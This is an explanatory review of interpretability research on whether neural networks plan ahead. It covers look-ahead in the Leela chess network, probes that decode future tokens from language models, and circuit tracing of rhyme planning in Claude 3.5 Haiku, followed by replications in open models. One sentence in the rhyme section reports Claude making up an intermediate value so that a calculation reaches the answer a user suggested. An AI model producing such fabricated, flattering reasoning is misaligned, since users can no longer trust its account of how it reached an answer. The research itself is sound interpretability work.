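To find out whether Leela represents alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines. Leela had to assign at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to each later move in both lines. The lines also had to use different squares, and the winning line could not end in checkmate. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions. The four groups in his main comparison had 36 to 111 puzzles each.

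Patching the landing square of one of the two first moves consistently made Leela more likely to choose the other. Patching the third move's square in one line often had the same effect. Leela's choice can therefore depend on later moves in both lines.

This doesn't show that Leela compares the lines before it produces its output. Its move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose Leela gives 50% to move A, 40% to move B and 10% to everything else. If an intervention halves B's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, A's probability rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. This would happen even if the network had processed the two lines separately.

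L12H12 did appear to process the lines separately, since it linked the third move to the first within each line but not across lines. A search might do no more than score each line and choose the one with the higher score, which is a simple kind of comparison. But this would count as search only if the scores came from evaluating where each line leads, which Cruz did not test. Jenner's informal finding that disturbing two checkmates together did disproportionate damage comes closer to testing this, because it is based on the value output, which does not divide a fixed total between moves.

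Cruz also built positions by hand in which two different first moves each led to checkmate in two. He found no such puzzles with the move pattern he wanted in the Lichess database, and he suspects Leela may never have seen any in training. Even in some simple positions, Leela chose neither move. In one of them, L12H12 still weakly linked the right squares, and the links became much stronger when Cruz changed the board to discourage the rook moves Leela had preferred. A dependable search should not fail because a position contains a second way to win. These are only a few examples, but such failures would be expected if Leela relied on learned patterns.

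### How Leela's choice changes from layer to layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers.

| Where the network stopped | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Leela's playing strength hardly changed between layers 5 and 11, then rose by more than 1,100 points. The rise began just after the layers where the third move's square mattered most. This timing fits the idea that look-ahead makes Leela stronger, but much else changed in the same layers, including its general move preferences.

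In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice followed by checkmate with a rook. At layer 6, the sacrifice was the most likely move, at 27% probability. By layer 9, a queen check that loses the queen had 49%. At layer 12, a rook move led with 52%, but in the final output the sacrifice had 88%. This sequence looks more like a series of rules of thumb than a search that gradually settles on the best line. But the method shows only which move Leela would choose at each layer. Information about a later move could already be present on other squares without having reached the squares that determine the choice.

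The puzzles that Leela solved at an intermediate layer and then got wrong are better evidence. Of these, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the player. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after Leela's chosen move. If Leela had reliably tried both moves internally and evaluated the results this well, it would usually have chosen correctly. Leela therefore does not imagine moves internally as reliably as it evaluates positions after the moves have been played.

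Look-ahead still contributed to many of the correct intermediate choices. The researchers selected 2,068 of these puzzles in which patching suggested look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the link from the third move to the first in head L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also cutting this link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when the researchers cut each head's strongest other link. Look-ahead could matter in a larger share of the puzzles, because the information may take other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the correct move might also have depended on simpler heuristics.

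### Evidence for a particular heuristic

If Leela relies on heuristics, researchers should be able to identify some of them and predict the effects of changing them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* partly does this for a preference for safe play. The researchers used hand-written terms from an old version of Stockfish to measure qualities such as king safety and the opponent's threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a quality, then averaged these changes, weighted by Leela's move probabilities. In the late layers, Leela increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

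The puzzles Leela got wrong often required the opposite, and 87.3% involved a sacrifice. The researchers therefore steered the activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's moves. Steering raised the share of puzzles Leela solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

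The account specifies what the heuristic favours, where it acts and how weakening it should change Leela's play. It is incomplete because the researchers don't know which computations implement the preference. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the steering must do more than remove an obstacle to solutions the network had already found.

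Researchers have also found heuristics where a general algorithm seemed more natural. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with collections of heuristics. Nobody has produced a similar account of Leela's tactical combinations. Such an account would have to identify, for example, the parts of the network that recognise the sacrifice on g6 and the parts that detect each exception.

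The evidence so far best supports a mixture. Leela uses information about future moves, but other preferences can outweigh it, and the network does not search reliably even over short distances. It is still unclear whether that information comes from a general procedure or many specialised patterns.

### Testing unfamiliar combinations

The commenter proposed an experiment to settle this. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate, removing one tactical pattern from the checkmate examples but keeping it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still use the moves it had learned to reach the final position and recognise the checkmate, while one that relies on patterns would not have learned to connect the removed pattern with checkmate.

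Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing pattern was narrow, especially if the two predictions shared most of their computation. This success might come from ordinary generalisation, so it would not be enough to show look-ahead. The commenter also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general procedure should adapt to them quickly, but Jenner thought useful patterns could explain most of any advantage here too.

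A more direct test would be to train a network on many rook checkmates but exclude every position in which a bishop can block one, then test it on the knight sacrifice with a black bishop on d2. A network that had learned only the familiar combination should still play the sacrifice, while one that worked through the moves should find the bishop's return to h6 and choose another move. Patching could then show whether the network's choice depended on the bishop's future square.

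Jenner points out that generality comes in degrees, so researchers could repeat the test while excluding broader sets of examples from the training data, from blocks on one square to blocks by any piece against any checkmate. The more of these cases the network could handle without training examples, the harder it would be to explain its success by stored patterns. Researchers would have to train new networks instead of using the released version of Leela, because the test requires control over the training data.

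## Does reading a future word from a language model show that it plans?

Reading a future word from a language model's activations does not by itself show that the model plans to write it. The activations may contain enough information about the text so far for a probe to predict the word, whether or not the model has already predicted it. With Leela and the Sokoban agent, researchers supported their probe results with interventions. Much of the early work on language models relied on decoding alone, and some researchers called the result planning.

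### Reading a few tokens ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied how much the activations at a single token and layer reveal about tokens beyond the next one. The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New", "York" and "City". The activations at "in" have to lead to "New", but they don't have to contain "York", because the model runs again after "New" is added to the text.

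The researchers' simplest method was a linear probe. Their most successful method copied the activations into a run on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. Instead of real words, this prompt consisted of ten lists of numbers trained to bring out the later text as well as possible. The researchers also supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" when it had to produce "York".

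At best, this method predicted tokens beyond the next one with more than 48% accuracy. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, reached 20.1%. The activations therefore contained more information about the later text than common word pairs could explain. Accuracy for these later tokens was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer.

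Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Decoding accuracy also depended on how confident the model was in its next token, rising from 26% when its confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Some of the decoded text may therefore have been the rest of a familiar phrase. They did not call their result planning.

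### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only for predicting later tokens. With breadcrumbs, the model computes information to predict the next token, and the same information also helps predict later ones.

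Ordinary training can produce both. Suppose we treat the weights used at each position *i* as a separate copy, *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and write *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* for the error in predicting the token after position *j*. Training adjusts the shared weights according to the sum

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j* ≥ *i*</sub> ∂*ℓ<sub>j</sub>* / ∂*θ<sub>i</sub>*.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with *j* > *i* train the model to do computations at position *i* that reduce later errors, since later positions can use the results through attention. Wu and colleagues removed these later terms, which they called myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier activations, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later use. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter for the task.

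The researchers first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch. The correct output is *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing sin(10*x*) for the current number never helps with the current output, but it saves work at later positions.

The ordinary model learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the stored values would never be used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe also found sin(10*x*) in the ordinary model's activations after the first layer. The probe could not have computed this value itself, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship.

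Wu and colleagues got different results for real text. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and measured the models' prediction error.

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05, and myopic training lost only 0.12 of that reduction, or about 6%. So most of the useful information in earlier activations was there because it also helped predict the next token. The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next token while using the ordinary model's earlier activations. Its error was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model loses little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

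The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, which the researchers tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. They describe the larger models as "planning for the future", and the quotation marks are theirs. But they started from models that had already finished ordinary training, so part of the gap might come from disrupting what those models had learned.

Pre-caching is also not the same as planning, so a large gap doesn't establish that a model plans. The stored value of sin(10*x*), for example, is an intermediate result and doesn't represent any output that the model is working towards. A model can also plan when the gap is small. If it represents *accountant* early and therefore writes "an", it is planning backward, but Wu and colleagues' test would count that representation as a breadcrumb because it helps with the next token.

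### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, made a stronger claim. They argued that a model plans some features of its entire response as soon as it has read the prompt. They let eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer prompts, then trained small nonlinear probes on the prompt's activations to predict six things about the response:

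- its length;
- the number of steps in a maths solution;
- which animal the model would introduce into a story;
- which multiple-choice answer it would give after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated with the real ones, especially in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. For the other four features, the probes did better than random guessing. They also worked, though usually less well, on a different dataset for the same task. When prompted to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

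Dong and colleagues count any such prediction as response planning if it is clearly better than chance. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because much about the response is predictable from the prompt. A request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. A probe could therefore succeed by reading how the model represents the request. The same information would also help the probe on a new dataset, since hard problems take more steps there too.

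A probe's ability to predict whether a model's answer will be correct is especially weak evidence of planning. If the activations reflect that a question is difficult or unfamiliar, the probe may predict a mistake that the model has not planned.

The researchers also used their probes at later points in the response to predict the animal and whether the answer was correct. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as an early overall plan, followed by more local writing and then a clearer plan. But the probes might fit activations less well in the middle of a response, and by the end the text itself provides more clues.

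### Reading the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole paragraphs from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the token that marks a paragraph break. They say a model plans at a given scale if information about text of that scale can be decoded before the model writes it.

One of their methods copied these activations into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model write. The other used a linear map to turn them into a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program converted into text. The researchers then measured how similar the resulting text was to the paragraph the model had actually written. A score of 1 would mean the two texts had the same representation in the model used for the comparison.

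| How the researchers obtained the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| Model writes again from the full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph, and revealed its subject better than its details. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the blank prompt. But only 3% shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the copied activations and 79% when the model wrote again from the full text. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its general subject.

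The activations at the paragraph break reflect the earlier text, but the blank-prompt and five-token baselines don't include it. The model can write a similar paragraph again from that text alone, as the score of 0.82 shows. A fairer test would predict the next paragraph from a summary of the earlier text and measure how much the activations improve the prediction.

The researchers also tested when the next topic becomes readable, using the larger model Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. The decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is "relatively myopic" and focuses mostly on the paragraph it is writing. At the break, information about the next topic helps the model predict the first word of the new paragraph, so the decoded topic could be a breadcrumb.

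Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how far the decoded information influences what the model writes.

### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object to treating decodability as planning, and they illustrate why with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the model writes 4, its activations must distinguish 4 from the other numbers, so a probe trained to predict the number three steps ahead can learn that 4 goes with 10. The probe will be right every time, even if the model only computes each number from the one before and doesn't represent 10 until it has written 8.

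The probe's predictions are already perfect, so a better probe or a larger test set would not show whether the model plans. The probe learns a regularity in the model's output, and such regularities are common in ordinary text. To distinguish a plan from a predictable habit, researchers have to change the supposed representation of 10 and check whether the model still writes 10. This is why Hanna and Ameisen's two-part definition requires the representation to cause the later output.

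### Replacing the supposed plan

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen applied this reasoning to Dong and colleagues' story experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

The probes broadly reproduced the original finding. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every layer but the first. Probes on two Qwen-3 models scored close to 0.6, and those on the other Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5.

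The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the activations at the second prompt's last token, in every layer, into the run on the first prompt and let the model continue. If those activations contained the choice of animal, the model should have switched to the second animal. Every model tested switched in fewer than 10% of cases.

The patch also removed the original activations at that token, yet fewer than 30% of cases showed any change in the animal. So the information the probes read was usually neither enough to produce the new animal nor necessary to produce the original one.

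This is good evidence against a plan stored only at the last token, but the model may also have stored the information elsewhere. Later tokens can attend to every token of the prompt, and the patch changed only the last one. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features contribute to the choice, researchers would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. They also report that the patch worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen models.

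They have another reason to doubt that the models were planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. The words before "fox" would fit many other animals, so the model might not have chosen the animal until it reached that word.

The experiment tested only one of the six features that Dong and colleagues studied, so it doesn't show whether information about length or the final multiple-choice answer influences the response. Dong and colleagues had already called this causal question a main challenge for future research, so the new result casts more doubt on their use of the word "planning" than on their measurements.

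### What decoding can establish

A probe's predictions about later text can be useful even if the model does not plan. Dong and colleagues suggest using them to allocate computing resources or to catch likely mistakes early.

Researchers need a baseline, like the raw-board probes in Sokoban, to show that the information comes from the model's own processing. For a language model, the baseline would be a separate classifier that predicts the response from the prompt alone. If the classifier did as well as the probe, the probe's success would be little evidence of what the model had worked out.

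To show that the model uses the information, researchers need to intervene in the original context. Pal and colleagues' copying method and one of Pochinkov and colleagues' methods were interventions, but both placed the activations in a context with little or no competing text. Their results show what the activations can make a model write under those conditions. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the rest of the story was still present, and the copied activations rarely determined the animal.

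The most informative control is to replace the decoded information in the model's activations with a specific alternative, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the model produces that alternative. The difference between information that can be decoded and information the model uses also matters for rhymes, since probes can sometimes decode a coming rhyme at the line break even when changing the activations there has no effect on the rhyme.

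## How was rhyme planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and what did the interventions show?

Lindsey and colleagues found rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing the last word of a couplet, "rabbit", back through the network to features that were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing those features changed both the line's ending and the words leading up to it. Most of the decoding studies lacked this kind of causal evidence.

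### Replacing neurons with features

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. The researchers therefore studied Claude through a cross-layer transcoder, a second network they trained to imitate the output of Claude's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method in detail.

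The transcoder has features where Claude has neurons. Each feature reads Claude's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x<sub>l</sub>* is the list of activations that layer *l* receives at one token, the features of that layer have the activations

*a<sub>l</sub>* = JumpReLU(*E<sub>l</sub>* *x<sub>l</sub>*),

and the transcoder's imitation of the layer's MLP output is

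*ŷ<sub>l</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k* ≤ *l*</sub> *D<sub>k→l</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*.

The transcoder learns the matrices *E* and *D*. The JumpReLU function sets every value below a threshold to zero, which switches most features off. Training penalises the transcoder for inaccurate imitation and for using many features at once.

The version for Claude had 30 million features. On average, only 235 were active at a given token, few enough for researchers to examine. The imitation was far from perfect, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

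Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active, and these labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the feature on every addition problem of a certain size, which is impossible for a concept like "rabbit".

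### From features to an attribution graph

If the transcoder simply replaces the MLPs, its errors build up from layer to layer. The team tried this on a small research model with 18 layers. Even with their largest transcoder for that model, the altered network's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.

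For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a corrected version called a local replacement model. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. They also copy the attention patterns from Claude's own run, so each position draws on earlier positions exactly as much as it did in Claude. The corrected version must produce the same output as Claude on that prompt because the error nodes make up every difference, so the match is no evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

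With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product. A source feature *s* contributes

*A<sub>s→t</sub>* = *a<sub>s</sub>* *w<sub>s→t</sub>*

to a target feature *t*, where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "rabbit" feature at the line break has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later feature that promotes the word "rabbit". It contributes 2. If the only other contribution is 1, the "rabbit" feature supplied two thirds of the input.

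An attribution graph shows these contributions for a single prompt, from the input words through the features to the output. It also includes error nodes, whose influence nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the features and connections that matter least for the output. This pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

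A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers simplify it further by hand, grouping features that have related meanings and similar roles. They need to do this partly because the transcoder tends to split one concept into many narrow features. For example, the team collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found that no single feature was active on all twelve.

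Researchers who group by hand may see what they expect to see. Lindsey and colleagues limited this risk by finalizing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

### The path to "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude took the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

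If Claude had improvised, as the team expected, one path in the graph should have promoted words that made sense and another should have promoted words that rhymed, with the two meeting just before the last word. The graph for "rabbit" looked different:

1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et" were active.
2. These activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
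3. Just before the end of the second line, the features at the line break activated others that promote the output "rabbit".

This path is simplified, and the full graph also contained features for words with an "ab" sound, like "grab". One feature in the late layers made "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers often see features like this and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are not certain.

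The representation of "rabbit" at the line break might have affected only the last word. To find out whether it also affected the words in between, the researchers computed a second graph, this time for "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted a group of features that are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a convenient way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit, so the graph suggested that Claude was already leading up to "rabbit" when it wrote "like", three words earlier.

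Together, the two graphs suggest both forward and backward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen later defined them. They also suggest planning further ahead than in the "is an accountant" example, since six words separate the line break from "rabbit".

Claude kept its plan on the line break, and it also stored other information on line breaks and punctuation. When a user made a harmful request, for instance, features representing that request were often active on the line break after it. In a poem, the line break is also the first position where Claude can use the whole previous line, and it has not yet written any of the next.

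### Changing the last word

To test the graph on Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned words and rhyme sounds at the line break, injected features for other words and sounds, and measured how the probabilities for the last word changed. These interventions strongly affected which word Claude predicted at the end of the line.

The injection of "green" is especially informative because Claude switched to ending the line with "green" even though it does not rhyme with "grab it". Claude had little reason to choose that word unless the injected feature caused it to. The researchers took the feature from a separate poem, in which it had represented the planned word. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

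The researchers then repeated the intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

Injecting "green" is the more informative half of this test. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was little to suppress anywhere else. The "green" feature was absent from the original run at every position, so it is more surprising that injecting it elsewhere did not work. If the injection had only made Claude more likely to mention green things, it should have had some effect at neighbouring tokens too. The test therefore supports the claim that Claude reads its planned rhyme from one particular position, although the researchers report the full sweep for only one couplet.

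### Changing the words in between

The graph for "like" also led to the prediction that, if the "rabbit" features had promoted the comparison, suppressing them would change the words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude replaced "like" with a transition that suited the other candidate, "habit".

Next, the researchers had Claude rewrite the whole second line under each intervention. They sampled 500 lines per experiment, enough to estimate how often each last word appeared to within about four percentage points. Claude restructured the line to reach a last word that matched the intervention. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a sensible line ending in "habit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that with "green" injected, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

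The interventions changed the last word of the line, and the earlier words changed to suit it. This is stronger evidence of planning than a change in the last word alone, which would have left a line built for "rabbit" with an ending that might not fit.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 of 50 lines if they tried both words in every poem. They do not report a comparison with random injections, but few poems about moonlight or bookshelves would end a line in "rabbit" by chance. The lines below are successes they chose to show.

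| First line of the poem | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |

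None of the new lines rhymes with the first line, so the injected word outweighed the requirement to rhyme. Some lines contain earlier words that closely fit the ending. For example, the pages "hop and bounce" before the word "rabbit", and the meadow is "verdant" before the word "green". Other lines use common phrasing, such as "like a" or "and", that could lead to almost any animal or adjective.

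One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents something broader than the word "rabbit", at least in that poem. This matters because a rhyme depends on the exact word, and a feature that represents a concept could set the subject of a line but leave the choice between "rabbit" and "hare" until later.

The 70% figure measures how often Claude wrote a line that ended on a word the researchers had supplied. An injected feature could have this effect even in a poem where Claude had not chosen a last word in advance, so the figure does not measure how often Claude forms such plans without intervention.

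Lindsey and colleagues also found Claude working backwards from a goal in a maths problem. The user suggested an answer to a calculation that Claude could not easily do, and Claude made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. In the couplet, Claude generated the goal itself.

### Did Claude compare the candidates?

Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and Claude used "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering several alternatives and see it as a sign that Claude does more than predict its own future output.

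There is good evidence that Claude represents alternatives, because the second candidate was already active before the intervention and then took over. But search also requires evaluating the candidates, and the interventions did not test whether Claude works out what kind of line each word would allow and chooses the word that allows the better line. Claude might choose "rabbit" only because the earlier text activates it more strongly, much as the Sokoban network takes the more active of two routes.

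The researchers also doubt that this way of storing alternatives could work for complicated plans. A single word can have its own feature, and several such features can be active together. But a model can't have a separate feature for every possible argument or story, so it would have to combine features to represent a longer plan. The researchers leave open how it might do so.

### What constrained patching guarantees

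The interventions used constrained patching, which affects how much we can conclude from each result. Researchers need this technique because each transcoder feature contributes to many layers. If they added a feature's contribution at every layer during an ordinary run, the change at layer 2 would already have affected layer 3 before they added the contribution there. They could count the same effect twice, and the excess could become large over many layers.

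In constrained patching, the researchers choose an intervention layer and calculate in advance what the MLP outputs up to that layer should be with the feature changed. They hold the outputs at those values during the run. After that layer, Claude's own MLPs respond to the change without constraint.

Suppose the researchers suppress a feature in layer 1 and choose layer 5 as the intervention layer. If the graph shows a direct connection from this feature to one in layer 3, the layer 3 feature is certain to weaken by the predicted amount. The attention patterns and MLP outputs are fixed at this stage, so the result follows from the same arithmetic that produced the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say researchers get this effect "for free". It would appear even if the graph were a poor account of how Claude normally works.

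The method also prevents the feature in layer 3 from having its usual effect on layers 4 and 5, because the MLP outputs there are already set. The intervention therefore tests the graph's predictions after layer 5. They can fail there if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect, or if a chain of influences in the replacement model does not exist in Claude.

For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in Claude's output. The output depends on layers that are free to respond to the intervention, and a change of words is easy to interpret. The method may partly guarantee that suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break weakens another feature that promotes "rabbit", but it does not guarantee that Claude will write a coherent new line ending in "habit".

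Tests on the 18-layer model show why researchers can't assume that the longer chains in a graph are accurate. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original network and to its local replacement, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs still predicted the relative size of the effects between features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts.

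The strength of the interventions is another source of doubt. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so the team usually pushes it to a negative multiple of its original value. They often use an activation well above the normal range to inject a feature. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They suspect large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest still supports the original output.

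Jacopin, who later tried to reproduce the rhyme experiment in open models, points out that Lindsey and colleagues do not report a numerical steering strength. This makes the experiment harder to repeat, and readers can't tell how far the "green" feature had to exceed its normal activation before it redirected the line. A very strong injection could show that Claude can write towards a word without showing that its own, weaker plans have as much influence. The original graph and the suppression of "rabbit" are better evidence about Claude's own plan because both concern features that were active without any injection.

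### How often the method finds a plan

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that Claude may not always plan its rhymes, or that the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word. Even 30 million features do not cover every concept in the model, and a plan that the transcoder failed to reproduce would be hidden in the error nodes. Claude could therefore plan rhymes in more than half of the poems, and the experiments do not set an upper limit.

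The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers call them a biased sample. They present each one as an existence proof, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. The poem study can support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often the model does this in its ordinary writing. Later tests of other models have had mixed results.

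The account is incomplete even in the successful cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation on short, simple prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

The most important omission for the couplet is attention. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after another "Aunt". Claude correctly continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is that attention selected this word because it had followed "Aunt".

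In the couplet, attention has to carry the plan from the line break to later positions. The graph shows that the "rabbit" features influenced "like" and then the last word, but not how Claude located the plan or why the same features first promoted a comparison and only later the word "rabbit". Some part of the network has to track how far the line has progressed and when the rhyme is due. The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues describe also keep the attention patterns from the original run, so they can't reveal effects that a plan might have by changing where the model attends.

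## Do other language models plan rhymes, and where do they store the plan?

Researchers can redirect the rhymes of many open language models by changing activations at a single token before the model starts the second line. In most of these models, this works only at the last word of the first line. Only two of the models tested so far can be redirected at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its planned word. Researchers also disagree about whether the other models plan at all, because a model without a plan could look back at the first line when it needed a rhyme.

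### What outsiders could test

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the original experiment, because both Claude and the transcoder trained on it are proprietary. Training a similar transcoder for an open model is possible, but Maar and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder for one model of modest size takes days to train on a high-end GPU.

Outsiders have instead studied open models, whose weights anyone can download, with tools that need less compute. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer, an open library for computing attribution graphs, with transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer, so it is simpler than the one for Claude. Jacopin used open cross-layer transcoders for four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, but had no software that could compute attribution graphs from them on a consumer GPU. Without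 a graph to show which features mattered, Jacopin searched for features that promote particular rhyming words. This search can miss a plan that the model stores in some other form.

Steering and activation patching don't require a transcoder, so researchers can apply them to many models. These methods can show at which token a change affects the rhyme, but they reveal less about what the model represents there.

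### Changing the rhyme at a single token

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of the lines to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. In each test, they added the vector at one token, either the last word of the first line (the cue word) or the line break after it. They reported results for whichever layer and position worked best.

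When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The exceptions were a few models that were already poor at rhyming.

To check whether the earlier words led up to the new rhyme, the researchers also ran a regeneration test. They took a second line that the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word. They also removed the first line, so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme with "brick", and had the model supply a new last word. If it chose "trick" or another word from the same rhyme family more often than chance would predict, the remaining words must have led towards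 that rhyme. The researchers estimated chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared.

Every model scored above chance. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme nearly as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one, so the steering usually changed more than the last word.

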